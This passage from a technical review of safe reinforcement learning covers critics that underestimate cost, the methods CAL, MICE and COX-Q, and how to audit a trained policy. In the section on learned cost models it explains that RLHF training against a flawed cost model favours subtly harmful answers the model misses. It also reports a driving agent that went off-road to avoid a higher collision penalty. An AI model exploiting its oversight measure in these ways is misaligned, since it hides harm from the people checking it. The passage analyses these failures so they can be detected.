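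CAL also did better than four other methods in a real advertising system that could update its policy only once a week. The system set bids for 47,244 advertisers, subject to a target return on each advertiser's spending. In the third week, CAL's violation rate was 18.15 per cent, compared with 20.88 to 23.12 per cent for the others. In the fourth week, it was 17.26 per cent, compared with 19.50 to 23.07 per cent. The advertisers' total payments, which the system tried to maximise, were more than twice those of the best alternative in both weeks. Because the experiment compared whole methods, it doesn't show how much the confidence bound contributed.

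A method's name in a results table doesn't show whether its upper confidence bound was active. Simsir and colleagues use CAL as a baseline on ten tasks, but they set k = 0 on nine of them, which turns off the bound. CAL's costs on those nine tasks therefore don't show whether the bound helps.

Too much pessimism about cost leaves part of the budget unused. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in an earlier method, LAMBDA. LAMBDA learns several plausible models of the environment, simulates episodes in each, and trains its cost critic on the result with the highest cost. The agent's cost ends up below the budget, and the paper notes that a less pessimistic agent might earn more reward while staying within the budget.

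### Extra cost near remembered unsafe states

The 2025 paper on underestimation proposes Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), which raises the cost estimate mainly in states similar to unsafe ones the agent has already visited. MICE stores unsafe states from recent episodes. When the agent reaches a new state, MICE finds the ten most similar stored states and adds a cost that grows with the similarity. The weight on this added cost rises when the critic's prediction is below the measured discounted cost and falls when the prediction is above it.

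In tests with a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and six random seeds, MICE reduced violations and earned about as much reward as the other methods. In four tasks with a speed limit, its average cost stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Its critic's error approached zero, so the result wasn't simply due to a permanently inflated cost estimate.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* reports a control experiment that replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants worsened performance, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. If only a higher estimate mattered, 5 should have been at least as safe as 3. The memory-based cost's benefit therefore seems to depend on adding the cost in the right places.

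A simpler remedy is to train two critics and use the higher prediction. In two navigation tasks, this reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it, probably because the critics' errors were still correlated. MICE came closer to zero error and had fewer violations.

These results don't fully isolate the effect of bias correction, because the extra cost also gives the agent a signal before it reaches a hazard. In the AutoCost experiments, a cost for moving closer to hazards also greatly reduced violations, although it was designed to improve the cost signal rather than to correct a biased critic.

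The proof that MICE's critic converges to the true cost also offers limited reassurance. It assumes that the critic is a table and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and an ordinary critic converges under those conditions too. The formula for the extra cost's weight also includes a factor of γ^n, where n is the number of updates. With γ = 0.99, this factor falls below 0.01 after about 460 updates, so the formula would then give almost no further correction to a critic that still underestimated the cost.

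### Off-policy results from 2026

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, a method that combines several critics that each predict a range of possible costs. COX-Q can discard the lowest predictions or give more weight to the highest ones. It also limits how far the agent departs from its current policy when it explores.

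In navigation tasks with rare costs, COX-Q's critics underestimated the cost early in training, while the agent was exceeding its limit. Later the error approached zero, and both training and test costs fell below the limit. Changing the exploration method made little difference in these tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, not exploration, is the main obstacle when costs are rare. The timing supports this conclusion, but an untrained agent may exceed its limit for other reasons, such as a multiplier that hasn't risen enough yet.

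COX-Q was also tested in a driving simulator. Each cell in the table gives the number of collisions in 2,000 test runs, followed by the number of collisions and off-road events during training.

| Scenario | SAC-Lag | CAL | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 / 1,570 | 186 / 1,544 | 99 / 1,665 |
| Intersection | 33 / 1,755 | 23 / 739 | 12 / 1,123 |
| T-junction | 55 / 1,965 | 36 / 1,675 | 21 / 1,794 |

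COX-Q had 42 to 48 per cent fewer test collisions than CAL, but more unsafe events during training in every scenario. Each method had only one training run per scenario, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The driving version of COX-Q also didn't discard any low predictions of cost, so these results can't show that discarding them prevents collisions.

All these agents still far exceeded the limit. A collision cost 10 and the limit was 0.01 per episode, which allows two collisions in 2,000 runs. At the intersection, COX-Q's 12 collisions and two off-road events give an average cost of 0.07, or seven times the limit.

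### When the cost itself is a prediction

So far, the recorded cost has been treated as correct, and the critic has predicted its total. In other systems, a learned model also produces the cost of each action. *Safe RLHF* (2023) does this for language models. People judge which of two answers is more harmful and whether each is safe, and a cost model learns to predict their judgements. Training then limits the cost model's average score while maximising a separate score for helpfulness.

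Updating λ with measured costs doesn't correct errors in the cost model, because the cost model produces those measurements. Suppose a team allows two harmful answers per 100. Its cost model flags 95 per cent of obviously harmful answers and 50 per cent of subtly harmful ones, and never flags a harmless answer. Before constrained training, nine in ten harmful answers are obvious, so the model flags 90.5 per cent of all harmful answers. If that mix stayed the same, two flagged answers per 100 would mean about 2.2 harmful ones.

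But training changes the mix of subtle and obvious harm. For the same reward, a subtly harmful answer has about half the expected cost of an obviously harmful one, so training favours subtle harm. If all the remaining harm is subtle, two flagged answers per 100 mean four harmful ones. Measuring the cost model's accuracy on the old answers would not reveal this.

A confidence bound on the estimated cost helps only if it accounts for the error that makes the estimate too low. Suppose 4 per cent of new answers are harmful, but the cost model flags only 200 of 10,000. A 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of flagged answers is about 2.2 per cent, well below the true rate of harmful answers. More answers would make the bound tighter without revealing the missed harm. Several cost models might give different results on subtle cases, but models trained on the same labels may miss the same ones.

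Even a cost written by hand can differ from the harm it stands for. Li and colleagues tried giving collisions a higher cost than less serious driving violations. The car then tended to drive off the road for the lower penalty instead of learning to avoid collisions. They ended up giving every type of unsafe event the same cost, which removed that incentive but also meant the cost couldn't show how serious an event was.

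Noisy cost labels can also undermine the remedies. The MICE paper notes that real costs may be unreliable, which would put the wrong states in the agent's memory. It suggests storing states according to their expected future cost instead. But if that expectation comes from a critic that underestimates cost, the memory could miss the states it is supposed to record.

### Auditing the final policy

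An auditor can divide the excess harm into three parts:

harm − limit = (harm − recorded cost) + (recorded cost − estimate) + (estimate − limit)

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 25 and training settles at an estimated cost of 25. In new episodes the recorded cost averages 28, and people who watch the recordings count an average of 31 pedestrian encounters. The robot is 6 over its limit. Estimation error accounts for 3 and encounters the sensor missed account for the other 3, so improving the critic would fix at most half the problem.

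The auditor should measure the final policy's recorded cost in episodes that were not used to train it or to choose between versions. The policy should run in the form and on the tasks planned for deployment. If the team changes the agent after seeing the result, the next audit needs new episodes.

For each episode, the auditor can record the critic's prediction at the start and compare it with the discounted cost that follows, using the same γ. Suppose the predictions average 1.9 over 400 episodes, the actual discounted costs average 2.5, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4. The critic then underestimates the cost by 0.6 on average, with a standard error of 0.2. Checking whether the policy stays within budget is a separate test, which uses undiscounted totals if the budget is undiscounted.

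Errors can cancel out and average to zero, so the auditor should also compare predicted and observed costs separately for different kinds of situation and action. Some errors can be found without running new episodes. For example, if every step costs between 0 and 1, any prediction below 0 or above 1/(1 − γ) must be wrong.

The training code shows which cost estimate the multiplier update uses. If the update uses an average over stored experience, as CAL does, the auditor should check that average too, because a critic can be accurate at the start of an episode but inaccurate for the stored states.

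To find harm that the cost misses, people who don't know the recorded costs should label a random sample of episodes or answers for harm. The sample must include cases with no recorded cost, since that is where missed harm would be.

Suppose a cost model flags 200 of 10,000 answers, and reviewers find that 180 of these are harmful. They also check 200 of the 9,800 unflagged answers and find four harmful ones. That suggests about 196 of the unflagged answers are harmful, for a total of about 376, or 3.8 per cent of all answers. Because the sample contains only four harmful answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the total is wide, from about 2.3 to 6.7 per cent.

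Even if reviewers found no harm in a sample of 200 unflagged answers, up to about 1.5 per cent of all unflagged answers could still be harmful, at 95 per cent confidence. They would have to check about 600 without finding any harm to lower that bound to 0.5 per cent.
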